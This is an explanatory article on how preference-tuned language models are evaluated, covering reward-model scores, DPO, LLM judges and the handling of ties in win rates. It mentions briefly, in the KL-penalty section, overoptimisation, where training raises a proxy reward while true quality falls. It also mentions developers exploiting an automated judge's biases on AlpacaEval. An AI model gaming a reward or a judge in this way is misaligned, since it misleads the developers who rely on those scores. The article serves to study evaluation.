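# Evaluating RLHF-tuned language models with reward-model scores and pairwise win rates

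## How preference fine-tuning works and what its evaluations try to measure

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training a chat model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people mark the one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more responses of the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To show that the training worked, developers usually report two numbers. One is the score that a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences, gives the new model's responses. The other is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response to that of a fixed baseline model.

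The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, describes preference fine-tuning as one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning largely adjusts style and qualities that people recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference fine-tuning is harder to evaluate because no program can mark a sympathetic reply right or wrong.

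### From preference pairs to a tuned model

A pretrained model mostly just continues text. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by training the model to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. The resulting model is called the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with demonstrations by hired labelers.

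In one prompt from the RLHF Book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A is sympathetic and suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and then resting. Response B curtly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking.

A labeler reads both responses and picks A. The choice shows only that the labeler judged A better than B, so A may still be a poor answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this point about preference data in general. Some labeling interfaces also record how strongly the person prefers one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training on it. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having labelers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields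 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. They typically take the SFT model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the labelers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The predicted probability that a labeler will choose A is then sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's actual choice. That loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B, so training changes the scores more when the labeler chose the lower-scored response. *Learning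 to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), came with a public dataset of 64,832 such comparisons for one task, summarising Reddit posts.

According to *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, that one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

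The next step is reinforcement learning, where the language model is called the policy, the field's term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for Ouyang and colleagues, with no human labels), and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for a human judgement that nobody collects at this step.

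Left alone, the policy can drift toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores deserve little trust. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the policy produces y, π_SFT(y|x) the same probability for the SFT model, and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far the policy has moved. If the policy has become three times as likely as the SFT model to produce response A, the logarithm is 1.1. With β at 0.5 the penalty is 0.55, and A is worth 0.65 instead of 1.2.

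Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues call the danger overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model (normally the SFT model) by e^(r/β), and then rescales. In the example, with β at 0.5, the odds of A over B rise about fivefold; with β at 0.1 they rise about three-thousandfold. The same relation also works backwards. The reward of a response equals β times the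 log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss written in the policy's own probabilities:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

Minimising the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without sampling from the model during training. DPO does not produce a standalone reward model, so a developer who uses it must get one from elsewhere to report a conventional reward score.

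Best-of-n uses a reward model but doesn't change the language model's weights. A program generates n responses to the prompt, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets n to 1,024 by default. The method needs no training beyond the reward model's, but it has to generate n responses for every prompt.

### The target of evaluation

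After any of these procedures, the developer wants to know whether people would prefer the tuned model's responses to the baseline's on prompts not used in training. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. An instruction is drawn from the distribution of interest, both models respond, and a human annotator records 1 if the evaluated model's response is better and 0 if the baseline's is. The target is the average of these records over instructions, which is the human win rate. An automatic judge predicts what the human would record, and its win rate estimates the human one.

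Ordinary benchmarks do not measure whether people prefer a model's answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model, with Vicuna-13B, a version they had fine-tuned on conversations. The pretrained model was competitive on conventional tests, but people often did not prefer its answers when questions were open-ended. When one conversation turned to how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

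Evaluators can choose whose preferences to measure and on which prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. They also hired labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred the tuned models to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. However, labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A win rate from that evaluation therefore measures something slightly different from what the reward model learned to predict.

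### Human raters, reward models and LLM judges

Human raters directly provide the judgments that evaluations try to measure. They can choose between two responses, grade a response (Ouyang and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings of overall quality) or list specific faults, such as an invented fact or a missed constraint. Collecting these judgments is slow and expensive. Lambert says a typical contract for preference data runs six weeks and a smaller one costs around $500,000. Those contracts are mainly for training data, but evaluation uses the same kind of labour.

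A reward model needs only a single pass over each prompt and response, so it takes little enough compute to run inside the training loop. It returns one number per response and no explanation. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic judges, notes that a reward model, unlike a pairwise judge, scores each response independently, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Stored scores therefore remain usable when evaluators add a new model to the comparison.

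An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In 2023 Dubois, Li and colleagues spent $6 on 1,000 simulated annotations, which they estimated was a fiftieth of the price of human ones. Zheng and colleagues distinguish pairwise verdicts, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from grades for single answers. Grading scales better to many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But grades can miss small differences, and they may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge can write out reasons for its verdict. Its verdicts can depend on the order of the answers, their length and which model wrote them.

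### From human votes to automatic judges

The early RLHF papers used human comparisons as their main measure. Stiennon and colleagues reported how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the original poster. Their tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 61 per cent, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions and used their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the main baseline. In a direct comparison, labelers preferred their largest tuned model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 per cent of the time.

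That second paper already used reward scores, though not for its headline results. The team used them to choose the final SFT models and the checkpoints of rival models. Two team members also each spent an hour writing introductory text to help GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team picked the winning text by reward score.

In 2023 language models replaced human annotators for much of the judging. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois, Li and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and measured win rates on 805 instructions against Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Judgments from GPT-4 with a single prompt matched those of human annotators 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66 per cent). Stronger evidence came from running the whole workflow twice, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings of training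 methods had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. This supports using simulated judges to choose between methods, but it does not show that any single simulated win rate equals the human one.

A month later, Zheng and colleagues presented MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, again about as often as humans agreed with each other. AlpacaEval, which grew out of AlpacaFarm's evaluation, became a public leaderboard, and by 2024 it used GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues report that developers could exploit the automated judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

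By 2026, research on preference training routinely reported judged win rates, with newer models as the judges. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports how often GPT-5-nano prefers a tuned model's output to a reference response when the two are shown in random order. The researchers checked the judge against three annotators on 60 items in each of two domains. It agreed with the humans 62 to 80 per cent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 69 to 77 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but a win rate alone gives no evidence of how well the judge agrees with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of small judges that run on local hardware, still treats human preference as an important reference for validating automatic judges.

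The developers of the largest models have shifted their public reporting toward long professional tasks. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, dates the chat-style benchmarks to 2022 and 2023 and describes the current period as one of end-to-end work, in which models run inside software that gives them tools and files. Human A/B tests and Elo ratings, he adds, remain in use for what benchmarks cannot measure. An Elo rating summarises a model's many head-to-head results in one number, and the gap between two ratings implies a win rate. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives an example from February 2026. The company worked with Anthropic to test Claude Opus 4.6 on 220 knowledge-work tasks before its launch, and rated it nearly 150 Elo points above GPT-5.2, which implies a win rate of about 70 per cent.

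Reward models and judges now also label the training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO on newly generated responses, used one list of scorers both to decide which responses the policy should learn to prefer and to compute the trained policy's win rates. The list included three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5.

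## Reward-model scores: what the number means and what it can compare

A policy's reward-model score is an average. The evaluator fixes a list of N prompts, samples a response from the policy for each one, runs the reward model on every prompt and response, and takes the mean:

S(π) = (1/N) Σ r(x_i, y_i)

Here x_i is the i-th prompt, y_i is policy π's response to it, and r is the reward model. Some evaluators sample several responses per prompt to make the average less noisy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The average score S has the same units as r, and their meaning depends on how developers train the reward model.

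### Only differences count

The derivation of DPO relied on the fact that the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, choosing a different constant for each prompt. The new difference is

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. Both sets of scores fit the preference data equally well.

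For the user panicking about a presentation, response A scored 1.2 and response B scored 0.4, which predicts a 69 per cent chance that a labeler picks A. Adding 100 to both scores would not change that prediction. If a response to another prompt, a request for a cake recipe, scores 3.0, the scores don't show whether it is a better answer than A, because no labeler compared the two and an equally well-fitting reward model could have given the recipe −3.0. Zero has no special meaning, so a negative score does not mean that a response is bad. In practice, one network produces all the scores, and similar prompts probably get similar offsets, but that similarity comes from the network, not from the labelers' choices.

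The offsets c(x_i) don't affect a comparison between two policies that answer the same prompts, because the gap S(π₁) − S(π₂) is then an average of same-prompt differences and each c(x_i) cancels. If the policies answer different prompts, the offsets remain and could account for the whole gap. Plotting the scores of two releases on one chart is therefore misleading if the developer replaced the test prompts between them.

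The scale of the scores is less arbitrary in theory, because the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first response. But the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's grows, so once a reward model orders all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss further. The spread of the scores therefore depends on how long the developers trained the model, how noisy their labels were and what they did to discourage overconfidence. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does not compare the absolute scores of reward models trained with several variants of the loss, because the models had different score ranges.

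To put two reward models on one scale, an evaluator can convert each one's scores to z-scores:

z(x, y) = [r(x, y) − μ] / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward model's scores on a fixed reference set, such as the SFT model's responses to the test prompts. Suppose one reward model gives the reference responses a mean of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and gives the policy a mean of 1.2. Another gives the reference responses a mean of 12 with a standard deviation of 4, and gives the policy 15. The raw gains of 0.8 and 3.0 look very different, while the z-scores are 0.5 and 0.75. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, normalised this way before comparing a reward model with a recalibrated version of itself.

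The z-score removes a single offset for the whole reward model but leaves the separate offsets for each prompt, which inflate σ. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the prompt offsets have a standard deviation of 3, the pooled σ is about 3.2, so a gain of one same-prompt standard deviation raises the z-score by only about 0.32. It is safer to sample several reference responses to each prompt, average the variance within prompts, and divide the policy's same-prompt gain by the square root of that average. Neither result can be read as log-odds, so the raw differences are worth keeping too.

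### Reward inflation

Adding the same amount to both responses' scores doesn't change the loss, so scores can rise during reward-model training without the model improving. Wang and colleagues observed this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model on Anthropic's public set of 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies. The scores jumped around the ends of epochs (full passes through the data), at roughly 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The training loss fell, but the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses hardly changed. Even at the best checkpoint, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

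A later checkpoint of a reward model can give a policy a higher score even when neither the policy nor the reward model has improved. Evaluators who track a policy over time need to use the same reward-model checkpoint throughout, and rescore older policies whenever they change it.

### What the score does well

Using a reward model saves the most evaluations when there are many policies to compare. Zhu and colleagues scored the responses of all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection to its 805 prompts. That takes about 184,000 evaluations per reward model, whereas having a judge compare every pair of models on every prompt would take nearly 21 million comparisons.

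The score is also repeatable. A conventional reward model does no sampling, so the same weights give the same text the same score, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The model also repeats its errors, so a repeatable score isn't necessarily accurate.

A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and the size of the gap between two scores carries information. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's and averaged the result across the ten models. When a prompt asked for a singer's home address, the preferred response refused, the rejected one supplied an address, and the average gap was 9.16. In another pair, both responses were near-identical questions about what kind of running programme the user wanted, and the gap was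 0.003. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original human label on 96 per cent of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, on 54 per cent where the gap was near zero, and on only 16 per cent of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, where the reward models sided against the label. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but its agreement with the human labels rose with the gap, a pattern that win-or-lose verdicts would have hidden.

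Finally, training already computes the reward at each step, so developers can plot it and quickly spot a run that has stalled or collapsed. However, optimising a score makes it weaker evidence of quality.

### Three policies with the same mean

Averaging the scores loses much of that detail. The table shows three invented policies tested on 100 prompts, all with the same average gain over the baseline.

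| Policy | Change in score from the baseline | Mean change | Median change | Prompts with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.2 on all 100 prompts | +0.2 | +0.2 | 100 |
| Q | −0.2 on 90 prompts, +3.8 on 10 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 10 |
| R | +0.4 on 95 prompts, −3.6 on 5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 95 |

Policy Q got slightly worse on nine prompts out of ten, but large gains on a few offset those losses. Policy R improved almost everywhere but gave five answers to which the reward model assigns less than a 3 per cent chance of beating the baseline's. If those five concern medication doses, the mean is the wrong number to look at. A median, a low percentile and a histogram of the same-prompt differences can be added without any further scoring. The last column is a win rate with the reward model as the judge.

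### Accuracy, ranking and teaching

People who call a reward model "good" may mean that it scores the response humans prefer higher in a given pair, that its average scores rank language models as humans would, or that training on it produces a better policy. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

A reward model can rank two language models correctly even if it misjudges many individual pairs of responses, because random errors average out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer model M's response to model K's on 70 per cent of prompts, and the reward model matches their preferences on 65 per cent of pairs, with its errors falling at random. It will score M's response higher on 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 56 per cent of prompts, so given enough prompts it will rank M above K. Systematic errors do not average out, so a reward model with 80 per cent accuracy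 can still rank a model too high if most of its errors favour that model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured both properties and then tested which of them predicts good training. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on responses by 20 models, along with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, each with 32 sampled responses. The benchmark can also evaluate LLM judges, and two of these show that judges with similar accuracy can differ in how well they rank models. With the same style of prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the voters on 66 per cent of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 65 per cent, but the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of the 20 models and the voters' was 0.95 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude.

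For the training test, the team used each of nine well-regarded reward models to tune a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The untuned Llama model first generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team then trained on these pairs with DPO. They put the nine tuned models and three untuned models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

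The best of the nine models reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model. The 44-point gap between the best and worst implies that the best would win about 56 per cent of comparisons against the worst.

Pair accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, which fits their suggestion that training exploits any weak spot. Spearman and Kendall correlation, which measure how well a reward model ranks whole models, barely predicted the results. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used accuracy benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results among these top models.

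With only nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. The team also looked at many combinations of metric and category, some of which would do well by chance. Still, the result makes sense, because in this set-up each reward model chose only between responses that one model had written to the same prompt. The ability to tell 20 different models apart does not necessarily help with that.

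*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the value of a reward model's accuracy depends on how developers use the model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The sixth category tests whether scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among right ones. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven right answers, and the gap between a right answer and a wrong one should be larger than the gap between "red" and "green".

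Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on seven standard tests. The score was less informative about PPO training, which was tested with 17 reward models. Each run started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, which averaged 54.1 on the downstream tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that performed about the same, near the 60.3 of a version of the model tuned with DPO.

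Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They had been trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, or on preference data with a different mix of prompts from the one used in PPO. The different starting model hurt performance most, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not fix the problem. This is surprising because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

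### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Reinforcement learning changes a policy by comparing the scores of responses that the policy itself is likely to produce. If three such responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the differences give training almost no signal. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 rank the responses identically, so accuracy is unchanged, but the variance is 1,600 times as large. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from the policy for a fixed prompt x. Multiplying all scores by k multiplies the reward variance by k², so comparing reward models on this measure requires normalised scores.

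They prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training does not have, so the experiments are needed to check whether the result holds in practice.

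The main experiment used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human judgement to provide the gold reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixes of data, and a sixth was made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate by construction, but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Those five ranked the policy's own responses correctly 59 to 66 per cent of the time. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward markedly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward even more than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

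After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues say that the relation can differ with other reward models. High variance alone is also not enough to raise gold reward. Among four public reward models tested on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and gold reward did not rise to match. The best of the four models differed from one policy to another.

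Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues also used only the order, to pick preferred and rejected responses. PPO, however, uses the sizes of the scores. This difference would explain why accuracy predicted success for best-of-n and DPO but was a poor predictor for PPO, though no single study has tested all three with the same reward models.

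### Reward models that favour particular policies

For evaluation, a reward model's most important property is how well it ranks policies. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 24 policies with known Chatbot Arena ratings, using five reward models to score each policy's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. Average scores from all five had a strong positive correlation with the ratings, so mean reward works reasonably well for separating weak chat models from strong ones.

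Individual policies could be far out of place. The clearest case was gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned on preferences. Its Arena rating of 1216 was well below GPT-4o-mini's 1272, yet some reward models placed it above much stronger models. To measure the error, Zhu and colleagues define a mismatch degree:

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

P is the win rate that the two Arena ratings imply, and P̂ is the win rate that the reward model implies, calculated by averaging sigmoid(score difference) over prompts. For this pair, P is about 0.42, so Arena voters would prefer GPT-4o-mini somewhat more often than not. The Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.639, which gives a P̂ of about 0.79, so it favoured the other model. Its mismatch varied by subject, from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. The other four reward models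 had mismatches between 0.16 and 0.55.

A prompt's offset cancels when two policies are compared, but a bonus for one policy's writing style remains in the score difference. Preference-tuned models seem to receive such a bonus. When Zhu and colleagues ranked all 228 AlpacaEval models by reward score, the top 60 included many preference-tuned models of around 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial models that lead the Arena. Such a bias would distort a developer's comparison of a preference-tuned policy with its SFT baseline.

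To correct this, they find the constant that brings P̂ into line with P when added to the favoured policy's scores. They then relabel 20,000 pairs using the adjusted scores and train the reward model further on them. The mismatch for Skywork fell from 0.639 to 0.03. Some of that drop is expected because the method fits the Arena ratings, but agreement also improved for two policies that the calibration had not used. Further training on 55,000 real Arena votes left the mismatch at 0.459 and reduced the reward model's accuracy elsewhere. Calibration requires existing human ratings for the favoured policy, which a developer testing a new model usually doesn't have. The test also uses Arena ratings as the ground truth for AlpacaEval prompts, although Arena visitors voted on different prompts.

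Reward models also inherit bias from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for Llama-based models.

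The ten models differed in other ways too, so the team trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training. The gap was smaller with larger datasets, and about 100,000 preference pairs or more brought the Llama and Gemma versions close together. The same amount of data did not close the gap between either of them and a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two public reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

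The study used one-word answers, which are very different from the paragraphs that policies write, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer responses. It also did not rank policies. But its controlled runs show that two reward models trained on the same human choices can still give high scores to different responses, and normalising the scores does not remove this difference. An evaluator who relies on reward scores should therefore use several reward models built on different base models and report each result separately. If the ranking of the policies changes with the base model, the reward scores have not established which policy people would prefer.

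## Pairwise win rates: definition, baseline, ties and ranking

A win rate avoids the arbitrary zero and scale of reward scores, because the judge compares two responses to the same prompt directly. For a policy π and a baseline b,

W(π, b) = E[v(x, y, y₀)]

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, y₀ is the baseline's response and v is the judge's verdict: 1 if the policy's response is better, 0 if the baseline's is, and 0.5 for a tie. E stands for the expected value over all four, since prompts vary, both models usually sample their responses, and a judge may not give the same verdict twice. In practice, an evaluator usually takes one response from each model on N prompts and averages the N verdicts.

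A pairwise win rate depends on the prompts, the policy's sampling settings, the baseline and its settings, and the judge. A reader needs to know all of these to interpret a win rate of, say, 60 per cent.

Sampling settings are easy to overlook, but they may affect the measured gaps between models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared models without top-p sampling, which discards unlikely words, because their tuned models gave better responses without it. The gaps between their untuned models were smaller than in an earlier experiment at the same company. The team thought the sampling change was the main reason, although the crowdworkers or their expectations might also have changed.

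Evaluators also differ in what they record as a verdict. A language model can give a probability instead of a choice, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) average such probabilities in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. If a judge gives the policy a 0.6 chance of winning on every prompt, averaging the probabilities gives a win rate of 60 per cent, while counting each prompt as a win gives 100 per cent.

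### Ties

Suppose a judge compares a policy with its baseline on 500 prompts and records 200 wins, 150 losses and 150 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives (200 + 75)/500, or 55 per cent. Dropping the ties gives 200/350, or 57 per cent. An evaluator can also report the three shares separately: 40 per cent wins, 30 per cent losses and 30 per cent ties.

The first two rules always agree on whether the policy is ahead of the baseline. Dropping ties divides the distance from 50 per cent by the share of prompts that had a winner, so here the 5-point lead becomes 5/0.7, or about 7 points. With many ties, the two rules can give very different win rates, as two more invented policies show.

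| Policy | Wins | Losses | Ties | Tie as half a win | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 200 | 150 | 150 | 55% | 57% |
| T | 50 | 0 | 450 | 55% | 100% |
| U | 300 | 200 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Policy U ranks first if ties count as half a win, and policy T ranks first if the evaluator drops them. Policy T is the safer change because it never lost to the baseline, but it tied on nine prompts out of ten. Counting ties as half a win is the better default because every prompt keeps its weight in the average. Publishing the numbers of wins, ties and losses takes no extra work and lets readers apply either rule.

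Ties are common enough for the counting rule to matter. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) counts 20.4 per cent ties among 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons. With automatic judges, the tie rate depends heavily on the judge model and the prompt. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 language models as judges on pairs of arguments that people had already compared. Mistral-7B, one of the smallest, produced up to 92 per cent ties when prompted to reason before answering, and larger models produced fewer. If 92 per cent of comparisons are ties, counting each as half a win keeps the win rate between 46 and 54 per cent, however good the policy is.

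A tie also does not necessarily mean that two models are equally capable. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) studied arena-style votes and found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict a draw better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does. If a question is very easy, both models probably get it right. If ties count as half a win, a test set full of easy questions will therefore pull every win rate toward 50 per cent.

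### The case for win rate, and its two premises

Evaluators could summarise preference data in many other ways, such as a median or a model's accuracy in ranking stored pairs. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) consider any rule φ that computes one number from a policy, a baseline, a distribution of prompts and the judge's preference probabilities. They prove that only a form of win rate satisfies two conditions.

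Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the policy and the baseline each have one fixed response to it. The score φ must then equal h(P), where P is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response to the baseline's and h is some strictly increasing function.

Prevalence-consistency requires the score of a mixture to be the weighted average of its components' scores. If a policy answers like model 1 on 70 per cent of occasions and like model 2 on the rest, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

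The theorem states that φ meets both conditions if and only if

φ = E[h(P(x, y, y₀))]

where the expectation runs over prompts and both models' responses. The proof is short. Any distribution over a finite list of prompts and responses is a mixture of cases with one prompt and one response from each model. Prevalence-consistency makes the total score a weighted average of the scores for those cases, and preference-consistency makes each of those scores h(P).

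Suppose the policy gives the user panicking about a presentation a sympathetic answer 80 per cent of the time and a curt answer otherwise. The judge prefers the sympathetic answer to the baseline's with probability 0.7, and the curt one with probability 0.4. With h(P) = P, the score is the ordinary win rate, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. Other choices of h give more weight to some differences in probability than to others.

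Preference-consistency excludes any measure that could reward a policy for giving the response the judge likes less, such as word count or a spelling score. Evaluators who want to know what the judge prefers have little reason to reject this condition, but those who care about something the judge cannot see do. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer about tax law to a hesitant correct one, an evaluator interested in accuracy will want a measure that rewards the correct one. The condition also ignores how much a difference matters. If nine out of ten judges prefer one response, P = 0.9 whether they reject the other for a typo or for recommending a dangerous dose.

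Prevalence-consistency also rules out medians, percentiles and worst-case scores, because none of them is a weighted average of the scores for separate groups of prompts. Dropping ties fails too, because groups with few ties then count for more than their share of the prompts. (The theorem itself assumes a judge that always picks a winner.) Accuracy on stored preference pairs and the DPO loss both fail because the policy may rarely produce the responses in those pairs. Zhang and Ranganath describe a policy that learns to rank the stored pairs better while producing more bad responses of kinds not in the data. Its win rate falls even though its loss improves, so they advise developers to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate.

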